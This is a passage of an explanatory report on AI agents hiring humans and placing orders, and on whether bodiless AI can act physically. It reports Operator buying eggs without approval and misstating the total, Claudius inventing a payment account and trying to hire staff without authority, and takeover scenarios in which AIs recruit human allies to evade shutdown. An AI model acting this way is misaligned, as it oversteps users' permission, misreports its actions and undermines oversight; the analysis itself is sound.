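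Rogers then applied for tasks himself. He got no answer about a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to take flowers to Anthropic, supposedly to thank the company for its chatbot Claude. The accompanying note advertised an AI start-up, which the listing hadn't mentioned. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. A last job, also an advert for an AI company, was to put up Valentine's Day flyers. It failed because the pick-up point kept changing and the flyers weren't ready.

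One reporter's two days in the site's first weeks can't show what a typical worker earns, but other accounts from that period are similar. Gadget Review found that the most heavily promoted job, holding up a sign for an advert, was really a contest that paid only three people. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them applied for a task following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

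In all these cases, the worker has to do the job before the client has hired anyone, which is a warning sign. Workers can protect themselves by not starting until the client has assigned them the task and the money is in escrow. Another warning sign is a task that mainly publicises the client, such as a post, a sign or a filmed stunt.

indy100's *AI is ‘renting humans’ for real world tasks it can’t do itself* reports that a listing offered $270 to anyone who would buy a live lobster from a fisherman, take the bands off its claws and return it to the sea while filming everything. Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator, did so in March 2026 and posted underwater footage, but the errand still ended in a dispute over payment.

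Klawfman, the bot behind the listing, announced that it had released the $270 from escrow, but Alvarez wrote that he had spent two days on the job "only to be ignored and not get paid". Klawfman's human handlers told Futurism that they had sent the payment but that something might have gone wrong, because RentAHuman "barely works for human users". Futurism also reported that the whole process wasn't strictly automated. The video is convincing evidence that Alvarez released a lobster, but there is no comparable evidence of where the money went.

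A few workers do appear to have been paid. Gadget Review names Pierre Vannier, the head of an AI start-up, who checked software settings for a fee. ITC.ua mentions an American who earned $100. Neither case reveals much about ordinary job-seekers, who were already desperate enough in February to fill the task board with adverts for themselves. In *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*, Wilkins quotes a Swiss architect offering building permits and another user who wrote, "I do anything".

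### Proof the agent can check

Agents can't see whether a task was done, so they need proof, but the proof they ask for is often weak. YeckehZaare had two people code each listing for 13 kinds of requirement and a third settle disagreements. Of the 779 tasks, 48.5% required physical action. Photos were the most common visual proof, at 37%, followed by video at 27%.

Among the 72 tasks with an agent or bot label, 75% required physical action and 57% required a photo, but only 3% asked for evidence of where the worker had been. Without that evidence, a photo of a shopfront may be out of date or copied from the web. Half of these tasks share one display name, so the percentages describe a handful of clients rather than agents in general.

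A system called GroundAssist used a better method for a simpler job. It paid people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours, and report the number they dialled and the time of the call. If two workers called separately and gave the same hours, the answer would be fairly reliable.

GroundAssist also shows how easily software can keep a worker's result from reaching the agent. Some of its tasks told workers to submit results to an address beginning 127.0.0.1, which on any computer refers to that same computer, so the results would not have arrived. The agent might then conclude that nobody had done the work. Mehta and Deshkumar take the address as a sign that a program, not a person, wrote the listing.

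Stronger proof can require workers to share more personal information or give more access to their accounts. Identity proof appeared in 31% of the tasks YeckehZaare studied, and 24% required workers to sign in to an outside account, verify it or post from it. A client doesn't need a worker's passport to confirm opening hours. YeckehZaare couldn't always tell whether a requirement was proof or part of the job, so these shares overstate what clients demanded only as evidence.

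### Worker safety and the platforms' rules

Some errands could put the worker or someone else at risk, and workers can't judge a request's purpose because they see only the instruction. An agent called Clawdia asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. This was probably a harmless stunt, but a stranger could use the same request to find out whether someone was there. Another listing was for a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and contact them in person.

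Mehta and Deshkumar also found eight tasks involving mass account creation or similar fraud, and four that involved impersonating someone else at work. One of the impersonation tasks offered $60 an hour to attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's professional profile. It came through the ordinary website, so a person rather than an agent may well have posted it. Requests for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up as long as their clients wanted, and some dubious posts carried the site's "certified" badge.

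Seven simple filters, such as one for requests to move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with one false alarm. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the filters after labelling those same tasks, so the error rate would probably be higher on new ones. They saw no sign of moderation, so even a mediocre filter would have been an improvement.

RentAHuman tells clients to check whether a worker's profile is verified, which helps the client more than the worker. In February, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found no mention of insurance or worker protection on the site. A courier offered $40 to collect a parcel would want to know about both before accepting, in case they fall on the way.

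Smaller platforms have published more specific rules. KlawWorker has three levels of identity check for workers, from a confirmed email address to a government ID, and lets agents require the highest level for sensitive tasks. It releases the payment when the AI agent approves the work, so an agent that wrote a vague request also decides whether the worker met it. CarbonSkills bans illegal and dangerous tasks, and if it doesn't settle a dispute over evidence within 72 hours, the worker wins. That default is fairer to workers, who have already spent their time, though it could reward someone who sends a fake photo.

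It is not known how well these rules work in practice, because the rival platforms have so little business. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open tasks and GoHireHumans had four.

### Booking through Thumbtack and Taskrabbit

Agents can also book workers through services that people already use. When Amazon announced its Alexa+ assistant in February 2025, it gave the example of the assistant using Thumbtack, one of Operator's launch partners, to find someone to repair an oven and arrange the visit. Neither Thumbtack nor Taskrabbit seems to have published how many bookings agents make, so these examples show only what is possible.

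Repairing an oven is ordinary work for a known customer with a real oven, so it avoids most of the problems of stunts and contests. The repairer might still not know that software made the booking. If the agent gave the wrong oven model, the repairer may arrive without the right part, and the customer will have to explain a request they didn't write.

Choosing the person also matters more when that person will enter a home. An agent can't rely on Taskrabbit's labels alone to make that choice. According to ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for Tasker Vetting and Qualification*, the company's terms state that labels such as "background checked" and "vetted" only mean that a worker completed a registration step. They don't guarantee skill or safety, and the client has to do any further checks.

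Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* also contain an arbitration agreement for users in the United States and Canada. An agent that opens an account to book a cleaner may therefore accept the agreement before the user has seen it.

Some newer platforms avoid home visits and errands. Humwork connects a stuck agent with a human expert, which its founders say on Y Combinator's site takes under 30 seconds. A programmer who answers a coding agent's question can show that the code now runs, which is much easier to check than a photo of a parcel.

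For a repair or cleaning job, the agent can save time by collecting quotes and comparing dates. The user should choose the worker, then read and approve what the agent has told the worker about the job, before the agent gives out the address.

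## How many orders agents place

AI agents booked four Uber rides and placed 500 Uber Eats orders in the week around Halloween 2026, according to etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026). Uber handled about 320 million rides and orders that week. At about the same time, 59% of holiday shoppers told the National Retail Federation, the US retailers' trade group, that they planned to use AI over the Thanksgiving weekend. Most people who shop with AI ask it about products and then place the order themselves, so many people can use AI to shop even though agents place few orders.

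### What counts as shopping with AI

PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Prompt to Purchase* gives the example of three runners who ask AI to compare $200 shoes. One then buys from a sporting goods website, another buys from Amazon because it has her card, and the third authorises an agent to order. A survey could count all three orders as purchases made after AI advice, even though an agent placed only one of them.

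People can also buy something inside an assistant without an agent submitting the order. In ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, users tapped "Buy" themselves without leaving the chat. Most of the more than 120 million Qwen orders that Alibaba counted in six days were also submitted by users, and coupons paid for many of them.

Some purchases happen inside an assistant and are also submitted by software. For example, Infostart reports that Amazon's Alexa for Shopping automatically buys an item once its price falls to a level the customer has set.

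### What Uber, DoorDash, Airbnb and Amazon have reported

Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, gave analysts the Halloween figures on the company's third-quarter results call, according to Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026). The 504 bookings come to about 1.6 in every million.

Uber can count only the agents it recognises, and an agent working in a customer's own browser may look like the customer. But even if Uber missed 99 of every 100 agent bookings, agents would account for only about 0.016% of the total. That total also includes customers who may have had no agent to use. In Mexico, for example, Expansión found no public confirmation that the main AI assistants can complete an Uber booking.

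Booking a ride in Uber's app takes 50 seconds on average, and reordering a favourite meal takes 90, so an agent can save little time. Low use of agents at Uber is therefore weak evidence about their use for purchases that take an evening of comparison, such as a TV.

DoorDash chief executive Tony Xu told analysts that the company had seen perhaps several hundred orders in total from some outside agents, according to 24-ore's *DoorDash pranon se agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale kanë bërë vetëm disa qindra*. According to secwatch.observer's *DoorDash Q3 revenue rises 34% to $4.6B* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US financial regulator, DoorDash took 993 million orders in the third quarter, which works out to about 500 every four seconds.

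Xu's number excludes DoorDash's own tools, including a chatbot it launched in June and an agent that takes orders by text, which it launched in September. Outside agents had made little difference by August, when DoorDash told investors that agentic commerce had "yet to move the needle", according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026).

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, also called agents' share of bookings negligible, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*, but the company gave no number. Agents might seem more useful for this than for ordering a pizza, since choosing somewhere to stay takes much longer, but Chesky suggested that many people enjoy researching their trips and don't want to leave this to software that can't judge the quality of a rental.

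Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that search engines brought in a very small part of the company's referral traffic and that outside agents were "a very small subset of that", according to Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025). Referral traffic counts visits from elsewhere, not orders. The remark is also more than a year old, and Amazon was already blocking agents when he made it, so it is poor evidence of how many customers would use one.

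These executives have some reason to play down agents, because investors may fear that agents will come between the apps and their customers. But Uber and DoorDash gave fairly specific numbers on investor calls, where a false figure could get them into legal trouble. Both companies also say they want to work with agent makers.

### What the shopping surveys asked

The holiday surveys mostly measure the use of AI for shopping research. The NRF's 59% comes from a poll by Prosper Insights & Analytics, and NDTV Profit's *Cyber Monday* lists the main uses as product recommendations (32%), gift ideas (31%), price comparison (25%) and managing budgets and gift lists (25%), with no entry for buying.

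Other holiday surveys range from 34% to 72%, largely because they ask different questions of different people:

- The research firm Gartner's 34% covers only people who are very or extremely willing to use AI for gift recommendations, according to IT-Online's *Consumers more willing to use GenAI for gift recommendations* (2026).
- The 65% in Narvar's *Sixty-Five Percent of Consumers Will Use AI to Shop This Holiday Season* (2026) covers anyone who plans to use AI for at least one part of their shopping, and the parts include budgeting and tracking parcels.
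- The 72% in Optimove's *2026 Holiday Shopping Will Be Driven by AI-Powered Discovery* (2026) includes people who consult AI only occasionally, and everyone in the sample had a household income of at least $75,000.

Narvar and Optimove both sell software to retailers, who are more likely to buy it if they think their customers are ahead of them.

PYMNTS Intelligence, which sells research on payments and retail, asked people about their latest purchase made with AI's help, and 60% of those purchases were at Amazon. (PYMNTS's *Amazon Wins 59% of AI-Assisted Purchases as Checkout Becomes the Prize* (2026) gives the figure as 59%.) PYMNTS is sometimes cited for a count of AI-assisted purchases, but it published only this share. Amazon blocks outside agents, so they can have placed few of the Amazon orders, though Amazon's own assistant may have placed some.

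The NRF figure closest to actual buying is much lower, at 6% of AI users who buy with AI, according to Infostart. It also reports that 45% said nothing would persuade them to let AI buy for them. Infostart reports these numbers third-hand and doesn't give the wording of the question.

If the 6% applies to the 59% who planned to use AI, about 3.5% of holiday shoppers buy with it. The NRF expected 182.7 million people to shop over the Thanksgiving weekend, so 3.5% would be roughly 6.5 million. This is hard to reconcile with a few hundred orders at DoorDash, unless most of these people used a retailer's own assistant or followed a chatbot's link to a shop. Many people might reasonably call either one buying with AI.

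Small changes in a survey's wording can have a large effect on the share of people counted as buying through AI. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Bain, 10% of US consumers had completed a purchase using AI, according to The Paypers' *Bain Company issues report on consumer trust in AI driven commerce*. iProUP's *Un informe reveló cómo el comercio agéntico ya transforma las compras online* (2026) reports a Bain figure of 64%, but that counts both people who have completed a purchase using AI and people who would be willing to.

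Visa's often-quoted 23% is the share of Americans who would trust AI to pay for things, according to The Paypers' report on Visa's Trust Index of September 2026. The index also found that 72% had tried an AI assistant, and Visa sells payment tools meant to close that gap. Surveys with other sponsors had similar results. In Bain's 2025 survey, 24% were comfortable completing a purchase using AI. In *Agentic commerce*, a study by Thoughtworks and Stripe in Australia and New Zealand, 22% would let an agent buy for them.

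A survey by the identity-software company Okta found that 31% of respondents were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without their review, while 41% wouldn't allow it at all, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. These answers don't show how many people would use a less risky agent that asks before buying.

### Bain's 0.4% and the problem of definition

Bain estimates that AI agents account for 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, which gives no date, method or definition for the estimate. An earlier Bain forecast counted transactions that agents "initiate, influence or complete" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). If the 0.4% uses the same definition, it may include many orders that people placed themselves after asking a chatbot for advice.

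The 0.4% figure is probably too high as an estimate of the share of orders that agents submit, since it is about 2,500 times agents' share at Uber. Part of the difference could be real, because some shops may get far more orders from agents than Uber does, and a worldwide figure could include Chinese assistants such as Qwen.

Two estimates of US online sales involving AI in 2026, both from the research firm EMARKETER, differ by a factor of about 35 because they use different definitions. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts "AI-driven commerce" at just under $50 billion, or roughly 3% of online sales. Digiday reports that the same firm expects agents to complete only $1.44 billion of online sales from start to finish, which is less than 0.1%.

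| What the figure measures | Result | People or orders covered | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to use AI while shopping | 59% | 7,956 adults, 30 October to 9 November 2026 | NRF, via NDTV Profit |
| AI as the main starting point for research | 23% | 2,191 US consumers, August 2026 | PYMNTS Intelligence |
| Amazon's share of purchases after AI advice | 60% | The same survey | PYMNTS Intelligence |
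| Buying with AI, method unclear | 6% of AI users | 2026 survey, sample not given | NRF, via Infostart |
| Buying with AI, method unclear | 10% | More than 2,000 US consumers, 2025 | Bain, via The Paypers |
| Trust in AI to handle payments | 23% | US consumers, September 2026, sample not given | Visa, via The Paypers |
| Agents' share of transactions, definition unclear | 0.4% | World e-commerce, undated | Bain, via Realtid |
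| Orders submitted by agents | 504 of about 320 million | Uber rides and orders, one week around Halloween 2026 | Uber, via etailment |
| Orders submitted by agents | Several hundred | DoorDash orders from some outside agents, period not given | DoorDash, via 24-ore |

### Forecasts for 2030

The consulting firm McKinsey and ICSC, a trade group for shopping centres, forecast that US agent-based commerce could reach $1 trillion in 2030, Realtid reports. Bain forecasts $300 billion to $500 billion, or 15% to 25% of US online sales. EMARKETER expects its broad category to reach nearly $300 billion.

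EMARKETER's narrow forecast is far lower, at $2.17 billion by 2030. Digiday prints "trillion", but this must be a misprint, because the forecast for 2028 is $1.76 billion and two more years of growth at 11% bring that to $2.17 billion. EMARKETER therefore seems to expect AI to influence many more purchases by 2030 while people still place nearly all of the orders.

US sales completed by agents would have to grow almost 700-fold, or about fivefold every year, to get from $1.44 billion this year to $1 trillion in 2030. McKinsey and ICSC may well be counting purchases that agents only influence, as Bain does. Reaching $1 trillion from EMARKETER's broad figure would take about 20-fold growth, which is still very fast but much easier to imagine.

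The forecasters have a commercial interest in broad definitions. McKinsey and Bain advise retailers on changes like this one, and EMARKETER sells research about them. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, estimated that AI and agents influenced about $3 billion of US sales on Black Friday 2025. A larger market makes these services easier to sell, although that doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

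Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) supports its case by noting that people once found it unthinkable to take a ride from a stranger or stay in a stranger's home. Uber and Airbnb made both ordinary, which shows that habits can change quickly, but the two are among the companies now reporting almost no business from agents.

### The 2026 holiday season

The early evidence from this season mostly covers plans and website visits. In September, people who reached US retail sites from AI tools were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors, Digiday reports, citing the software company Adobe. In August 2025 they had been 9% less likely. AI tools may now be sending shops more serious buyers, since many of these visitors had probably settled on a product before they clicked, but the increase doesn't show that agents placed the orders.

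Neither the big retailers nor the agent makers seem to have published how many orders agents placed over the Thanksgiving weekend. ChatGPT Wallet had been out for only two weeks by then. The NRF forecasts $1.013 trillion of holiday spending in November and December, according to Abasto's *NRF Survey*. Even if agents handled all of the $1.44 billion that EMARKETER expects for this year in those two months, that would be about 0.14% of the holiday total.

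### Who could count agents' orders

The best measure would be the number of orders that agents submitted and merchants fulfilled, as a share of all orders at the same merchants over the same period. Counting only fulfilled orders would exclude orders that were cancelled or failed because a card was declined.

Agent makers are best placed to report how many orders agents place. OpenAI and Meta can record what their agents submit, even when the order looks like an ordinary customer's to the shop. They may not know whether the shop later cancelled an order, so they would need to check their records against the shops' records.

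Merchants know which orders they shipped and which were returned, but often can't tell which ones came from agents. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that retailers can't tie agents' visits to sales. Card networks could count payments across many shops when agents use the tokens the networks issue for them, but they would miss purchases an agent made with a card saved at the shop.

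Walmart may be able to publish a useful count of agent orders sooner than most companies. It has welcomed outside agents, and it lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday. To enforce the cap, Walmart presumably has to know which orders an agent placed.

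## What the orders show about software acting in the physical world

A shopping agent has no body, but it can have a carton of eggs delivered across a city. Some people doubt that AI could be dangerous without a body, and grocery orders answer the simplest version of that objection. They don't test a harder version, which is that people would refuse to do harmful things for a machine.

### Can an AI without a body do anything?

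In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, objected that a newly built AI would be "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world", and would have to talk to people to achieve its goals. He compared it to Stephen Hawking, the paralysed physicist, who was far more intelligent than his cat but couldn't make the cat go into a carrier.

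In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023), the economics writer Noah Smith wrote of chatbots that "all they do is talk," and only when someone tells them to. He argued that they couldn't use a banking system unless people built and trained them for it.

The usual reply is that an AI can get people to act for it. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could make money, recruit human allies and control robots remotely. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a similar number of AIs without bodies.

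Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the same reply in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could get help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking", much as some crime bosses ran their organizations from prison.

Smith's Noahpinion post *Updated thoughts on AI risk* quotes a plan Yudkowsky described in 2022, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. The AI then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, which starts the construction of tiny machines that kill everyone. The plan relies on extraordinary biology, but it begins with the AI placing an online order and getting a person to run an errand.

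Hawking's cat is a poor comparison for such steps because a courier, unlike a cat, can be paid to cooperate. With groceries, the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone, since the shop's software offers the job to a picker. Cegłowski's argument is much stronger for things people don't want to do. He adds that even bodies and weapons don't guarantee success, citing the Australian soldiers who tried and failed to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s.

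Crime bosses are also an imperfect comparison, because they had money, loyal associates and a frightening reputation before they went to prison, while a shopping agent starts with one user's account and card. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a language model that led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. That is decent evidence that people will act on false information, but nothing suggests that a crowd that came for a parade would have followed orders.

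Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot safety organisation, treat the need for people as a limit on AI. They write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future AI that has no body but can order materials, direct people and run laboratory equipment through a computer. The two descriptions are compatible, because software that needs people can do a lot while they cooperate and much less when they refuse.

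### The argument in premises

Applied to shopping, the reply has three premises:

1. Software can submit an order.
2. Businesses fulfil the order without checking whether a person or a program clicked the button.
3. People then move real objects.

It follows that software without a body can cause physical effects.

Consumer orders show that software can submit an order and that people then move the goods. Some businesses check orders placed by software. Amazon blocks outside agents when it recognises them, and ChatGPT Wallet requires a face or fingerprint check before it pays. But many shops don't check, and software can still act in the physical world by ordering from them.

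Software could cause physical deliveries long before language models. Amazon's Dash button sent detergent to people's homes, and a supermarket's stock system can bring a lorry across the country by reordering milk. Newer agents differ from these systems mainly in how much they decide.

An argument that AI is dangerous needs further premises, and ordinary shopping provides very little evidence for them. The software would have to pursue something its users and developers don't want, and get money and an identity without anyone's consent. People would have to do harmful work for it as readily as they deliver groceries, without anyone noticing in time to stop it.

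### Project Vend, a shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how, in 2025, the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make many more decisions than a grocery order requires. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius had written instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy, which also said that Andon Labs' staff could do physical work such as restocking for an hourly fee.

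Claudius chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, but the shop lost money. Another employee's joking request for a tungsten cube started a craze. Claudius bought many metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

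People did more of the work than Claudius's messages suggested. Its email tool couldn't send real emails, so it never contacted an outside wholesaler. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius, and Andon Labs employees stocked the fridge. On 1 April, Claudius announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that this was impossible, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

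The second phase went much better. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that newer Claude models ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. But the agent also had better tools and stricter procedures, and Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

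Anthropic still didn't let the agent pay for anything itself, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. Employees also stopped some bad plans. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire them as a security guard. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and backed off when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were also ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

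Project Vend shows that a language model can choose a shop's stock for months, with a lot of help. It is weak evidence that strangers would follow a model's instructions, because Andon Labs had agreed in advance to do the physical work. The egg order is better evidence, because the person who delivered the eggs was doing an ordinary job and had no part in an experiment.

### Five questions for judging a case

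These cases can look more alike than they are, because each ends with someone carrying something. Five questions help to separate them:

- Who set the goal? An agent that buys the wrong eggs for someone who wanted eggs has made a mistake. An agent that buys things nobody asked for raises a more serious concern.
- Whose money and identity did it use? If they belong to a user, the user can cancel the card or close the account.
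- Who could have stopped it? Someone who could have intervened but knew nothing about the order was not much of a safeguard.
- What physical act followed? A listing or a promise doesn't count until somebody does something.
- Could the agent repeat it at scale? This depends on whether each repetition needs another person's agreement.

The table applies these questions to an ordinary grocery order, Operator's egg order, the lobster errand from RentAHuman and Project Vend.

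| Question | Confirmed grocery order | Operator's unapproved eggs | The $270 lobster errand | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The user | The user asked for the cheapest eggs, but Operator went on to buy them | Unclear, because the bot had human handlers | Anthropic and Andon Labs, in written instructions |
| Whose money and identity? | The user's | The user's saved card and shop account | Apparently the handlers' money, under the bot's name | The experiment's money, with people making the purchases |
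| Who could have stopped it? | The user when approving, then the shop or the bank | The user, if he had been watching, or the shop or the bank | The worker, the handlers or the website | Staff at Anthropic or Andon Labs |
| What physical act followed? | Someone picked and delivered the groceries | Someone delivered a dozen eggs | A man bought a lobster and released it into the sea | Staff obtained the goods and stocked the fridges |
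| Could the agent repeat it at scale? | Yes, with the user's approval each time | Yes, if the same fault affects many users | Only with a willing worker each time | Only with staff at every site |

People appear to have supplied the money in all four cases, and they set the goal in at least three. The lobster errand is the hardest to judge because it is unclear how much the bot's handlers did. If they wrote the listing, the bot contributed little more than publicity.

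The egg order differed from the confirmed one mainly because nobody was in a position to stop it. The shop and the bank had no reason to refuse a valid card, and the only person who knew the order was a mistake had walked away from his computer.

In these cases, the agents with the most freedom were also the hardest to deploy widely. Claudius made hundreds of small decisions, but it needed staff at every fridge. A grocery agent could place orders in thousands of towns, but if its confirmation step works, it buys only what its users have approved. A dangerous agent would need both freedom and reach. Operator's egg order combined them on a small scale, because Operator exceeded its permission and could use a delivery network that covers much of the country.

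### How much do the limits matter?

The most important limit at present is that agents usually depend on someone else's account, because banks generally require a person or a registered company to open one. Karnofsky expects AIs to get around this by recruiting people who rent servers and buy property in their own names. That could work, but each recruit is another person who might back out, make a mistake or talk to the police.

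The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, as someone who got rich anonymously. Nakamoto posted a design on an internet forum, kept some of the currency and became a multibillionaire, but has apparently never spent most of it. The example is therefore much better evidence that a program could acquire wealth anonymously than that it could turn that wealth into buildings and laboratories unnoticed.

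Another major limit is that the orders were for ordinary goods. A grocer has no reason to question an order for a dozen eggs, whereas many companies that make DNA to order screen both the sequences and the customers. An agent that can buy eggs may therefore be unable to complete the order in Yudkowsky's plan.

Smith's 2023 essay makes a related point about the people an AI might hire. If someone would release a bioweapon because a stranger paid them, he argues, then sooner or later a human fanatic will pay them, so the priority should be to secure the weapons. This is good advice about where to put the defences, but it overlooks how easily software can contact many people. A fanatic would need a lot of time to approach 1,000 strangers and would probably get caught, while an agent could message that many in an afternoon, although the number of messages might also expose it.

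The small sums matter less, because they mostly reflect what users wanted to buy, and the agent that negotiated for a speaking slot at Davos agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs. Merchants' blocks are also a weak safeguard against anything serious, because a blocked agent can try another shop.

A refund limits the user's loss but doesn't reverse the order's physical effects. When a customer returns a dollhouse, two vans have still made unnecessary trips, and a refund for the lobster would leave it in the sea. Easy returns therefore address worries about wasted money well but do little about harm to other people.

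### Limits that companies can remove

Several of these limits are company policies. Anthropic chose not to give Claudius a way to pay. OpenAI requires approval for every Wallet purchase, though it plans to let users approve some purchases in advance. Smith claimed that language models couldn't use a banking system unless someone built them to. Less than four years later, OpenAI had built an agent that could pay with a card.

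Smith has since revised his view of the danger in Noahpinion, for reasons unrelated to shopping. He writes that he did not foresee language models writing and running code on their own, and he now thinks this could help someone design and produce deadly viruses. He still expects AI to need people "as its agents in the physical world for years to come".

A policy can be a strong limit on an agent if the agent's developer doesn't control it. For example, neither an agent nor OpenAI can switch off a bank's identity check, and the bank has a good reason to keep the check because it may have to pay for fraud. The developer, however, has an incentive to reduce its own approval prompts, since an agent that asks less often is more convenient and easier to sell. The checks run by banks and suppliers therefore seem more likely to last than those inside the agent.

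The other main reason to doubt the limits is that models are improving. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within the same year, and after the first phase Anthropic already thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". Better models could also be more persuasive, or better at finding the one supplier that doesn't check its customers.

But greater ability doesn't remove every limit, since an AI that negotiates better still has no passport to show a bank. In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin now expects the industry to create minds as intelligent as people's, which she used to doubt. She still thinks "mastery of the physical world must flow through interaction with the physical world". If she is right, an AI would have to learn from real attempts, and people might take warning from its early failures. Shopping agents are one way to get that practice,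 though, because developers can use each wrong carton or missed delivery to improve them.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The orders are ample proof that software can cause physical effects, so it is wrong to say that an AI is harmless simply because it has no hands. But Cegłowski made a more careful argument in his talk. He said that an AI would have to get what it wanted from people, as shopping agents do.

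Software can also act against its user's wishes, as Operator did when it bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without his approval. This doesn't show that Operator had an aim of its own. Fowler did want cheap eggs, and the agent reported the purchase afterwards, although it got the total wrong. A system working against him would have had a reason to hide the order. None of the unapproved purchases described here looks like an attempt to gain money or power at the user's expense.

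Mistakes can still do considerable damage if many agents make the same one. Anthropic warns of cascading effects when several agents based on similar models go wrong for similar reasons. Suppose a faulty update made a million users' agents each place a $31 grocery order overnight. The bill would be $31 million, shops would run out of staples such as eggs, and couriers would face a million unwanted deliveries. But customers would notice by morning, and the agent's maker could switch it off. Agents also place far fewer orders than this now, and Uber Eats counted 500 from them in a week.

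The claim that software could act catastrophically depends mostly on evidence other than these orders. In his essay, Karnofsky assumes that AIs would attack people and examines whether they could win. He also assumes that AI can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He responds to the objection that people could unplug the servers by saying that the AIs could move to property that officially belongs to human allies.

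The orders remove one bad objection to Karnofsky's argument, but they hardly affect its most disputed assumptions. Someone could accept all of the argument's claims about paying people and still reject its conclusion, for example because they doubt that so many AIs would share a goal or keep a plan secret. The argument could also convince someone who has never seen an agent buy groceries.

Smith's current fears also depend little on shopping. He thinks a robot uprising is unlikely soon, because an AI would need to control mining, chip production and robot manufacturing to do without people. He worries more about automated biology laboratories, where a person with bad intentions might need few helpers. Unlike a courier, who can refuse a strange parcel, a laboratory machine will run whatever its software accepts.

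A purchase would be much stronger evidence of danger than an order for eggs if the agent had earned the money itself, opened an account without a person's help, or got the supplier to skip a safety check that it applies to human customers. The closest case so far is Dan Botero's agent, which looked for paid work but still relied on a card he had given it.
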